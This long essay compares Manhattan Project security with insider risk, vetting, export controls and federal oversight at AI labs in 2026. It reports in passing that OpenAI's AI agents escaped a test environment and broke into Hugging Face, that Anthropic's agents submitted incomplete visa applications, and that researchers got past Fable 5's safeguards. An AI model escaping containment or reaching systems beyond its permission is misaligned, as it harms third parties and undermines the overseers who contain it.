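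Nobody outside the labs knows how many foreign nationals work there. No lab has published a count that could verify claims that Chinese nationals make up a "double-digit percentage" or "a large fraction" of research staff. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* is typical in describing many of Anthropic's employees as foreign nationals, and implying the same of the other major labs, without giving numbers.

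The available counts cover AI researchers in general. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, for the figure that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. In MacroPolo's edition on 2022, however, 38 percent was the share among top researchers at American institutions, and the worldwide share was higher.

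Neither measure is based on citizenship. CSET's category includes an American who studied at Oxford and an immigrant who became a citizen twenty years ago. MacroPolo classifies people by where they went to university at about eighteen, and many of them have since become Americans. Conference authors are also mostly academics, whereas a lab's employees include salespeople and lawyers. If the labs' researchers resemble the conference authors, it is quite plausible that a double-digit percentage of them are Chinese nationals. Whether that holds for all employees is a guess, and "a large fraction" is too vague to check.

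### The argument from pressure

The case for treating foreign staff as a weakness usually runs like this:

1. A foreign state can put pressure on its nationals abroad, or on their families at home.
2. The labs employ many nationals of states that want their secrets.
3. So the labs are more exposed to theft by those states.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Chinese law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Under Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring back people whom Beijing accuses of crimes, operatives flew one man's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press him to return. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that the country has drawn AI researchers home with the Thousand Talents recruitment programme as an incentive and Fox Hunt as a threat. That evidence is about moving people to China, and it doesn't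 establish that anyone has been forced to spy from inside a lab. Ding wanted to get rich, and nothing in the public record of his case suggests coercion.

In the autumn of 1949, Klaus Fuchs told Harwell's security officer that his father was taking a post at Leipzig, in the Soviet zone, and asked whether this might leave him open to Russian pressure. By then he had been voluntarily passing secrets to the Soviet Union for eight years. MI5 used his father's move as an excuse to question him.

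The second premise is probably true of Chinese nationals, though the figures have the gaps just described. The conclusion also depends on nationality remaining a useful guide once an employer starts acting on it. Suppose a lab of 5,000 people has 1,000 employees from a hostile state and five insiders working for that state, four of them its own nationals. These figures are invented and favour the argument. An employee from that state is then sixteen times as likely to be a spy as anybody else, but 996 of the 1,000 are innocent. A lab that dismissed all 1,000 would lose a fifth of its staff and still have one spy. The hostile state would also look for recruits of other nationalities. Soviet intelligence had almost no Soviet citizens to call on inside the Manhattan Project, and used Americans, Britons and a German.

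Most of the Manhattan Project's foreign scientists had fled the governments that might have pressured them, and the Soviet Union, which stole the bomb's secrets, was not the state they had fled. Most Chinese engineers at AI labs in San Francisco, by contrast, have kept ties to China. They visit and have parents there, and China is the state that American officials worry about most. These ties give a state attacker more people to approach and more leverage over some of them, which raises the number of attempts and perhaps their success rate. Nobody has measured by how much.

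### Los Alamos without its foreigners

Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States. They were Theodore Hall; David Greenglass, an Army machinist who passed on sketches and part of the triggering mechanism; and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom historians identified as a Soviet source only in 2019. If Groves had barred everyone born abroad from the laboratory, he would have excluded only the fourth, Klaus Fuchs, who gave Moscow the best account of the bomb it received.

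Losing Fuchs would have hurt the Soviet project. Its leaders feared American disinformation and trusted the implosion design partly because it came from two sources. With Hall alone, they would probably have tested more and moved more slowly. One spy among the foreign-born scientists is also a higher rate than three among the couple of thousand other employees, but a single case is weak evidence that foreigners were a greater risk.

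Excluding foreign-born scientists would have set back the American bomb project. Los Alamos would have had to do without Fermi, Frisch and Peierls, as well as Bethe, who headed its theory division; Segrè, whose discovery forced the laboratory to adopt implosion; and Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of making implosion work. Others might have done this work eventually, but it seems very unlikely that they would have done it by July 1945, and the project's leaders thought they were racing Germany.

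### Qian Xuesen

The United States did exclude a leading foreign scientist a few years later. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935 on a scholarship, became a protégé of the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held a clearance during the war while a Chinese citizen. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American mission to question the Nazis' rocket engineers.

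In 1950 the FBI alleged that Qian Xuesen had belonged to a Communist group in the 1930s, which he denied. The Army withdrew his clearance. Unable to do his work, he decided to go back to China. Customs officers seized his papers as he was about to leave. The government held him for two weeks, ordered his deportation, and for five years refused to let him leave because of what he knew. He left in 1955, while American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating over captured American airmen. Within a year or so he was running China's new missile research academy, and in 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

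Nobody ever proved that Qian had spied, so opponents of exclusion cite him as a case in which suspicion created the danger it was supposed to prevent. But he had already thought about returning to China, his knowledge was five years old when he left, and Soviet engineers supplied the missile that China copied first. Still, the United States had taken away his reason to stay, and it could not take back what he had learned. An AI researcher who leaves for Beijing today takes the same kind of knowledge, and the government has no ready way to hold them for five years first. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* lists pushing out Chinese AI talent as one way the United States could squander its lead.

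### The licence order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government briefly did to Anthropic what Groves had declined to do to Los Alamos. Anthropic had limited access to its model Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block such work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in vulnerable code, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

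On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, that required a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the wording. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the stated fear was use of the models by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

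According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. It called the flaw that prompted the order narrow and minor, and thought the order disproportionate.

Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The order also made no distinction between allies and adversaries, so a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence just as a Russian one did. In the Office of Rep.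 Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other companies' models had the same abilities and whether his department had tested them.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. So for four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could use the more dangerous model without a licence but still needed one for the model with the safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to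 the government and work with it on future releases.

None of those published promises concerned staff vetting. The order was aimed at what outsiders might do with the models, and it also covered foreign employees because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California like shipping it abroad. The order is therefore poor evidence that the government had found a problem with Anthropic's foreign researchers. However, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to reporting that Just Security cites. A future order might target those employees directly.

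### Who counts as a foreign person

The legal term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people such as refugees, according to the statute as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the same exemptions for the rule on showing technology to foreigners inside the country. During the June episode, a rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, had lost access to the company's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains that the order did not apply to him because he holds a green card.

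Alfozan was a permanent resident, so the order would not have touched him had he worked at Anthropic. Nor would it have touched Ding. Applied to the people in this history, the two kinds of rule give these results:

| Person | Citizens only | Licence for "foreign persons" | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi, 1942 | Barred | Exempt as an immigrant | Ran the first reactor |
| Klaus Fuchs, 1944 | Barred | Licence needed | Spied for the Soviet Union |
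| Theodore Hall, 1944 | Admitted | Exempt | Spied for the Soviet Union |
| David Greenglass, 1944 | Admitted | Exempt | Spied for the Soviet Union |
| Linwei Ding, 2022 | Barred | Exempt | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, 2026 | Barred | Exempt | Charged with illegal recording; denies it |

Even the entry for Fuchs makes the licence rule look better than it is. The June order applied to every country, but ordinary export rules depend on the person's nationality. Under those rules, telling Fuchs a secret would have counted as telling Britain, which the United States had already agreed to do.

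### Vetting by role, and the objection to singling people out

Just Security argues that labs should vet people according to what they can access. Defence contractors already have "technology control plans", documented procedures for who may see controlled technology, which the labs could adapt. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking, would also be asked about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would undergo something close to a security clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

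The middle tier borrows from the rules on arms exports, which do not allow decisions based on nationality alone. Employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with a government's agents. This is a better test than nationality. Alfozan's alleged contact with a member of the Saudi royal family would count whatever his immigration status, provided that Saudi Arabia was on the list. Hall would have passed because he had no such contacts until he made them himself. Fuchs would have failed if the test had been applied honestly, but MI5 knew the facts and excused them.

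Some people will still need licences. Each application covers one employee, who must stay off the controlled work while it is pending. The arms rules call for refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security expects labs to keep them away from weapons-related tests. Labs would also have to log employees' questions to internal models and the answers, because a model can produce a controlled fact that no stored file contains. The 2026 presidential memorandum on lab security offers government help with vetting. That could spare a lab from handling counterintelligence findings itself, which matters in California because candidates there can ask for a copy of an outside investigator's report.

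Such a scheme can end up judging people by origin again, since "contacts with China" describes nearly everyone with parents there. Under the China Initiative, a similar US effort that ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged dozens of scientists, most of them of Chinese descent. Several cases ended in convictions, so Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) goes too far in describing nearly all the charges as dropped. But many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed funding or affiliations rather than theft, and prosecutors abandoned a number of them, including the one against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Discrimination law also limits employers. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a government claim that its export checks had demanded extra documents from permanent residents.

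Mint quotes one advocate of tighter rules, Amy Kremer, who chairs the group Humans First, calling the situation a national security threat because a spy can learn a great deal about a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. She is right about what a spy can learn, but a ban on foreign persons would not have covered either of the two cases reported alongside her warning, Alfozan's and Ding's.

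Blanket suspicion also weakens security. If China's security services visit an engineer's parents there, the engineer may be the lab's only source of warning. Many foreign engineers hold visas tied to their jobs and, if dismissed, have about sixty days to find another employer or leave the country. An engineer in that position will report the visit if the company is likely to help, but will probably keep quiet if the likely result is losing access, then the job, then the right to stay.

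## Army command and company security teams

Admirers of weapons programs credit military control, which combines three powers: setting the security rules, investigating people who may have broken them, and punishing those who did. The Army held all three in the Manhattan Project. Its officers had undercover agents and access to FBI information, and their general could have a suspect posted to the Pacific. A private AI lab sets its own rules, investigates within narrow limits, and can do little more to an offender than dismiss and sue him. If an engineer reports that Chinese officials have visited his parents, the lab can change his passwords and find him a lawyer, but it has little means of learning who the visitors were.

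### Setting the rules

Secrecy in fission research began as a voluntary effort by scientists. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, but the Americans at first declined. In 1940, after war began in Europe, a National Research Council committee persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers. From June 1940 the government's uranium committee followed Army and Navy security rules on classified documents, clearances and compartmentation.

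The Army inherited a security system when it took over the atomic bomb program in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the program's leaders turned to the Army partly because they thought it could best enforce foolproof security in wartime. They wanted to keep the Axis powers from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, to avoid spurring Germany to speed up its own work, and to take the enemy by surprise. The program was also about to sign contracts with many industrial firms and hire tens of thousands of people, far more than the civilian security staff had handled.

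Groves believed in central control and kept control of the security rules himself. He was also responsible for delivering the bomb, so he had to weigh secrecy against speed, and he chose speed when the two conflicted over Oppenheimer. Military command allowed him to put secrecy first but did not require him to.

A lab's chief executive is in much the same position. The head of security can propose that researchers work on locked-down machines, but the executives decide whether the delay is worth it. Executives answer to investors and watch what rivals release, and staff have complained of hurried testing, so they are probably under at least as much pressure to move fast as Groves was. Outsiders set few limits on the decision. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but the law lets them choose the level of protection.

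OpenAI's program is an example of rules a company wrote for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using previously unknown software flaws and passwords that had leaked online. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes OpenAI's response. The company uses AI to check code changes, search its systems for routes an attacker could take, and sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them. People still make the high-impact decisions. OpenAI also said it would keep investing in basics such as isolating networks and limiting access.

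OpenAI's plan mainly guards against intruders who come in through software, including the company's own agents. It has little to do with choosing or monitoring staff, although OpenAI says its overall security program also covers insiders and foreign states. The company can change any part of the plan without anyone else's approval.

### Lansdale's network

In 1942 the Army put Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, in charge of the project's counterintelligence. He visited the Army's regional commands and asked each to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the officer's own commander. Lansdale's group worked in the Pentagon under a cover name, the Investigation Review Branch. It formally belonged to Army intelligence but in practice answered to Groves.

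During 1943 the Manhattan Project also built up its own counterintelligence corps, which eventually had eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. A branch officer usually worked alongside the engineer in charge of the local work and served as that engineer's security officer. He took orders from project headquarters but kept in touch with Army intelligence in his region. Field teams sent regular written reports to a single evaluation office, whose files became a main source of information for the whole program and for Groves's briefings to his superiors.

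The War Department nearly broke this system up when it decided to transfer domestic counterintelligence, including the files on individuals, to the regional commands from January 1944. Groves responded by moving Lansdale's whole unit into the project and making Lansdale his special assistant. The project drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool and hired many civilians. Not counting the civilians, that was about one investigator for every 770 workers at the project's peak.

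Investigators hid microphones, photographed suspects with telephoto lenses and took undercover jobs. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and another started as a bellhop and became bell captain within months. Others posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers.

An agreement of February 1942 divided counterespionage inside the United States between the FBI, the Army and the Navy. The Army was responsible for its own organisation, including civilians who worked for the War Department or lived on military sites, and for much of the munitions industry. The FBI kept most of the rest, including the Communist Party organisers and Soviet diplomats who were trying to reach the project's staff. The Army therefore usually investigated the project's insiders, while the FBI investigated their outside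 contacts.

The arrangement worked adequately at Berkeley and Chicago. In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member at the Berkeley laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work there. By February 1943 FBI and Army agents knew that information was leaking, and they traced it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In April 1944 the FBI discovered a Soviet agent, a trained engineer, who had been collecting information from employees of the Chicago laboratory and had already sent much of it to the Soviet consulate in New York.

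### What the investigators found and missed

The totals look impressive. The project's internal history, as FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports, counted more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Agents also carried out more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, which has long campaigned against excessive government secrecy.)

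Most of the Manhattan Project's leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The project also suspected sabotage but never established that enemy agents had committed any. When somebody drove nails into vital electric cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

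These figures reflect how hard the investigators worked but give little indication of how many spies there were. The internal history nonetheless claimed that quick action in each espionage case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Officials left this passage out of the first release by mistake and declassified it in 2014. Aftergood dates the text to 1944. By then the FBI knew how much had left the Chicago laboratory, and Fuchs was already meeting his courier in New York, so the claim was wrong even before the worst losses at Los Alamos.

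Project security learned in 1945 that there had been spying at Los Alamos, but it took years to identify the spies. Greenglass began passing information early in 1945, a few months after Hall, but investigators did not identify either man until 1950. They identified Fuchs more than five years after he first met Gold. Investigators identified Fuchs and Hall from decoded Soviet cables, after the wartime organisation had handed the bomb program to a civilian agency. Fuchs's confession then led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass.

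Detection took months at Berkeley and years at Los Alamos, probably because the spies worked differently. The sources at Berkeley went through Communist Party members, whom the FBI was already watching. At Los Alamos, Hall and Fuchs dealt with Soviet intelligence through couriers and had legitimate access to what they passed on. An investigator who followed known Communists or looked for people asking about work outside their own jobs would not have noticed either of them.

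Another explanation, from the historian Alex Wellerstein, is that the project aimed its secrecy largely at the Axis powers, Congress and the public. The Army's stated aims in 1942 support him on the Axis powers, and the project deliberately hid itself from Congress. In 1943 the Secretary of War persuaded Senator Harry Truman to call off an inquiry into the Hanford plant, and until early 1944 hardly anyone in Congress knew what the project's money was for. The secrecy worked against those targets. Officials found no Axis espionage against the project, and the bomb surprised Japan and most Americans.

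Groves later gave a different account, telling the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. His agents did spend much of their effort on Soviet contacts, so Wellerstein's explanation fits the secrecy rules better than it fits the investigations. Hiding a project's existence does little against a government that already has agents inside the project. A frontier lab advertises its products, so it cannot hide its existence and must do without the part of the Army's system that worked best.

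### What a company can investigate

A lab's security team can log the files an engineer opens, check badge records and camera footage, examine company laptops, and hire private detectives to follow somebody in public. It cannot search a home, open private mail or tap a private phone. California law generally bars it from recording a confidential conversation unless everyone taking part agrees. A lab that hid microphones in its offices, as Groves's agents did, would risk the kind of charge that Alfozan now faces.

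The Google case shows the limits of a company security team. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google learned in December 2023 that Linwei Ding had uploaded some of its files, about nineteen months after he started copying. Ding told a company investigator that the files were a record of his own work and that he had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned of his start-up, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account. Only the government could search the house, and it became involved only after he had resigned.

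OpenAI moved much faster, finding the hidden recorder about two days after somebody installed it, although the conference room had no camera. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company said it used its own AI models to understand the device and trace it to an employee, and that it referred the matter to the FBI.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's spouse had submitted questions about building, hiding and remotely controlling an audio recorder. Most employers would normally need a court's help to see such questions, but an AI company that runs the chatbot may already hold this evidence, subject to privacy law and its promises to users. Lansdale had no comparable source of information, and it will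 make some of a lab's own staff uneasy.

Detection took two days at OpenAI, nineteen months at Google and about five years at Los Alamos. These times cover only thefts that someone noticed, so they don't show that company investigators are better than the Army's. The Army's totals in 1945 did not include Fuchs because nobody had noticed his theft yet.

The Fuchs case also shows why company logs would not be enough to catch a spy. A complete record of the papers he read would have looked normal, because his job entitled him to read them. A government intercepted and read the cable that exposed him. In June 2026 OpenAI published *a blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists access to classified intelligence first among the federal capabilities "that no private company can replicate".

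A lab depends on officials for warnings about foreign operations, and one without cleared staff may get only a vague warning that it cannot check. Officials also have a reason to stay silent, because a warning can reveal how they learned of the threat. The government chose not to prosecute Hall in order to protect its codebreaking, and it might sacrifice a company's interests for a similar reason. Groves had some of this difficulty too, because the codebreakers' results came too late to help him, but he did get the FBI's reports on Soviet diplomats while they were still useful.

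### Punishing offenders

The Army usually gave careless talkers only a reprimand, a warning that the Espionage Act could apply to them, and an order not to do it again. The internal history describes patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers as more reliable than threats. An AI lab's staff may be loyal to their employer or to what they think AI can do for the world, but it is harder to ask them to keep a commercial secret for the sake of soldiers at the front.

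The Army's heavier measures required no trial, since it could have suspects dismissed and then draft them. It could end a leak quickly without proving anything, but it could also ruin an innocent man. Martin Kamen, a chemist who had helped discover carbon-14, lost his job at Berkeley in July 1944 after agents listened to his dinner conversation with Soviet consular officials. The National Counterintelligence Center does not name Kamen, but its account of a Berkeley scientist who gave the Soviets details about reactors, chemistry and the newly arrived British team closely matches his case. Kamen denied passing secrets. Prosecutors never charged him, and in the 1950s he won a libel suit over newspaper reports that had called him a spy.

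A lab can dismiss somebody just as quickly, as OpenAI did with Alfozan. But someone who is dismissed can then join a rival or leave the country, and the lab can only sue or try to persuade prosecutors to act.

Prosecutors mostly have to rely on trade-secret law, which protects information only if it is valuable because others don't have it and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab that guards a method badly can lose legal protection for it. A rival who discovers the same method independently, or works it out by studying the product, has not stolen a trade secret. Economic espionage, the more serious crime, is even harder to prove, as the judge's ruling in Ding's case showed.

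American law protects nuclear weapons secrets more broadly than company trade secrets, and with harsher penalties. Since 1946 it has treated data on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, whoever that person works for and however well they guard it. Secrecy laws can also make gross carelessness a crime, whereas careless handling of trade secrets is usually a matter for the employer.

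### What Washington took on in 2026

The federal government became more involved in lab security during 2026, mostly by giving tasks to its own agencies. On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to speed up military and intelligence use of AI while protecting the models from foreign theft (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

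One paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals directly with the labs. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These "may" include sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet staff, staging mock attacks and improving data centre security. They may also cover distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs. The agencies had to develop some kind of partnership, but they could leave out the intelligence and the vetting. A lab can decline to take part, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

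An executive order of 2 June had taken a similar approach to new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it asks developers to voluntarily share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three steps. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

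None of the accord's four commitments mentions the theft of weights or the vetting of staff. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists unauthorised access to technical systems among the subjects covered, but this refers to the companies' models accessing other people's systems. The accord is voluntary, and the government does not appoint the auditors. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A good auditor might well notice weak security around a model's weights, but the commitments do not require auditors to check it.

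The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October, has a broader mandate. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, one of the four officials whom NSPM-11 directed to form partnerships with the labs. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems.

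The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter asks for recommendations under the government's existing powers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says the Force is considering mandatory reporting. In that article, Clayton gave the example of a test in which Anthropic's agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department, so his immediate concern was what models do to outsiders.

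Clayton also told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities" for AI companies, and he cited the recorder at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable, though he did not say that a state was behind it. But Trump wants the Force to keep the United States ahead, a goal that competes with security, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Groves faced similar pressure, but he could enforce the security rules he did adopt, whereas Clayton has no such command over the labs.

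The FBI already investigates thefts from AI companies. In the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), its director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. On the day of that announcement, 13 October, the Attorney General created a task force that includes the FBI and the National Security Division to coordinate the department's AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that when the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. This notice places no duty on the labs, but it could help investigators connect a theft at one lab with a theft at another, much as Groves's evaluation office brought together reports from eleven cities.

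According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum behind the task force mentions preventing "misuse" of AI by foreign states and calls for guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures. Such guidance could eventually give companies a reason to tighten security if prosecutors treat careless labs more harshly than careful ones.

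No federal law yet sets a minimum standard for guarding model weights. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, thinks the Congress elected in November could pass one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he proposes requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and he expects support from both parties. The President has resisted binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin's case rests partly on his view that it is "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies. He gives no evidence of a particular theft, and the intelligence agencies are better placed than the labs or Congress to know whether he is right.

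## Closed sites, separated knowledge and rented computers

Groves also put the bomb laboratory on a guarded plateau in New Mexico, a protection that did not depend on catching anyone. Isolation keeps outsiders away but does not limit what the people inside can learn. Compartmentation limits insiders to the information their work requires. For AI labs, it also matters who owns the computers, because the owner's employees may be able to reach the machines that hold the secret. A program can have any one of these protections without the others. Los Alamos was isolated but fairly open inside, while the Chicago laboratory was strictly compartmented but stood in the middle of a city.

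### Inside the fence at Los Alamos

A barbed-wire fence surrounded the site, and another separated the laboratories from the houses. Military police guarded the checkpoints day and night. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), badge colour showed how much a worker was allowed to know. Construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required. Senior scientists wore white badges, which admitted them to Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress and unsolved problems. Nobody could travel between project sites without Groves's permission.

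Los Alamos residents shared one postal address, a numbered box in Santa Fe, and from late 1943 censors read their mail. Security officers questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles in his letters to his wife. Theodore Hall and the college friend who became his first courier reportedly arranged a meeting by mail, using a code based on Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*, and no censor caught it.

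AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* goes too far in claiming that Los Alamos staff could not communicate with the outside world at all. They wrote letters, shopped in Santa Fe and took leave, and the spies used these freedoms. Hall was on leave in New York when he offered to spy for the Soviet Union. On a Saturday in June 1945, Klaus Fuchs drove his own car to Santa Fe and gave Harry Gold a description of the plutonium bomb. Gold then took a bus to Albuquerque, where David Greenglass gave him sketches the next day.

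Isolation slowed the spying. While Fuchs worked in New York in 1944, Gold met him at least five times in about half a year. After Fuchs moved to Los Alamos that August, Soviet intelligence did not know where he had gone and lost touch with him for about six months. Gold then saw him once in Massachusetts, while Fuchs was on leave, and only twice in New Mexico. But Moscow learned far more from those few meetings than from the earlier ones, because Fuchs had more to tell.

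No foreign agent is known to have entered Los Alamos without a job there. The site was probably very good at keeping out strangers, but the Soviet Union got secrets from people who worked there.

### Compartments and their price

The Army's need-to-know rules called for employees to work in small teams that did not inspect or discuss one another's work. The civilian committees had applied such rules mainly to research, but the Army extended them to almost everything, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. It split up plant blueprints so that no single person could work out much from them. Companies could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Managers told workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false story about what the plant made.

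Compartments also separated the laboratories. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They allowed only information that would help the work at both places, and excluded production reactors, weapons and the timetable. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and set out how they should do so. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

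These rules did limit some of the losses. According to Gold, Fuchs could tell him in New York only that the diffusion plant might be in Georgia or Alabama, but it was actually in Tennessee. Greenglass, a machinist, knew the parts his workshop made and what he could pick up from conversation. His sketches were crude compared with Fuchs's report, although a machinist would have understood less of the physics even without the rules.

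Scientists complained bitterly that compartmentalisation held back their work. Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that without it, scientists would have realised sooner that enough uranium-235 for bombs could be produced, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". He had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war, and nobody can check the figure. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month because of the policy. James Franck, a German-born physicist, admitted after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and time.

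Keeping knowledge separate could also be dangerous. Feynman later described how workers at Oak Ridge stored enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place, especially near water, could start a chain reaction, because the Army had kept the physics from them. After another Los Alamos physicist noticed the problem, Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew about the danger.

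Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings at which cleared scientists could discuss one another's problems. The laboratory's hardest task was to combine results from many groups, so compartmentalization was weakest for the people who combined them, including Fuchs. George Koval, an American-born Soviet agent whom the Army drafted and trained for the project, had wide access through a more junior job, checking radiation levels in many buildings at Oak Ridge. Few people suspected him until Russia honoured him in 2007, and historians still disagree about how much he passed on. Koval's counterpart at an AI lab would be a system administrator, who may understand little of the research but can open most of the files.

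### Work in cities and factories

Much of the bomb project took place in cities and suburbs rather than behind a fence in the desert. The first reactor was under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The Berkeley laboratory was on a hillside above a university campus. Fuchs spent his first months in the United States working in a Manhattan office and rented an apartment in the city. In a residential suburb of Dayton, Ohio, the chemical company Monsanto processed polonium for the bomb in an indoor tennis court owned by an executive's relatives.

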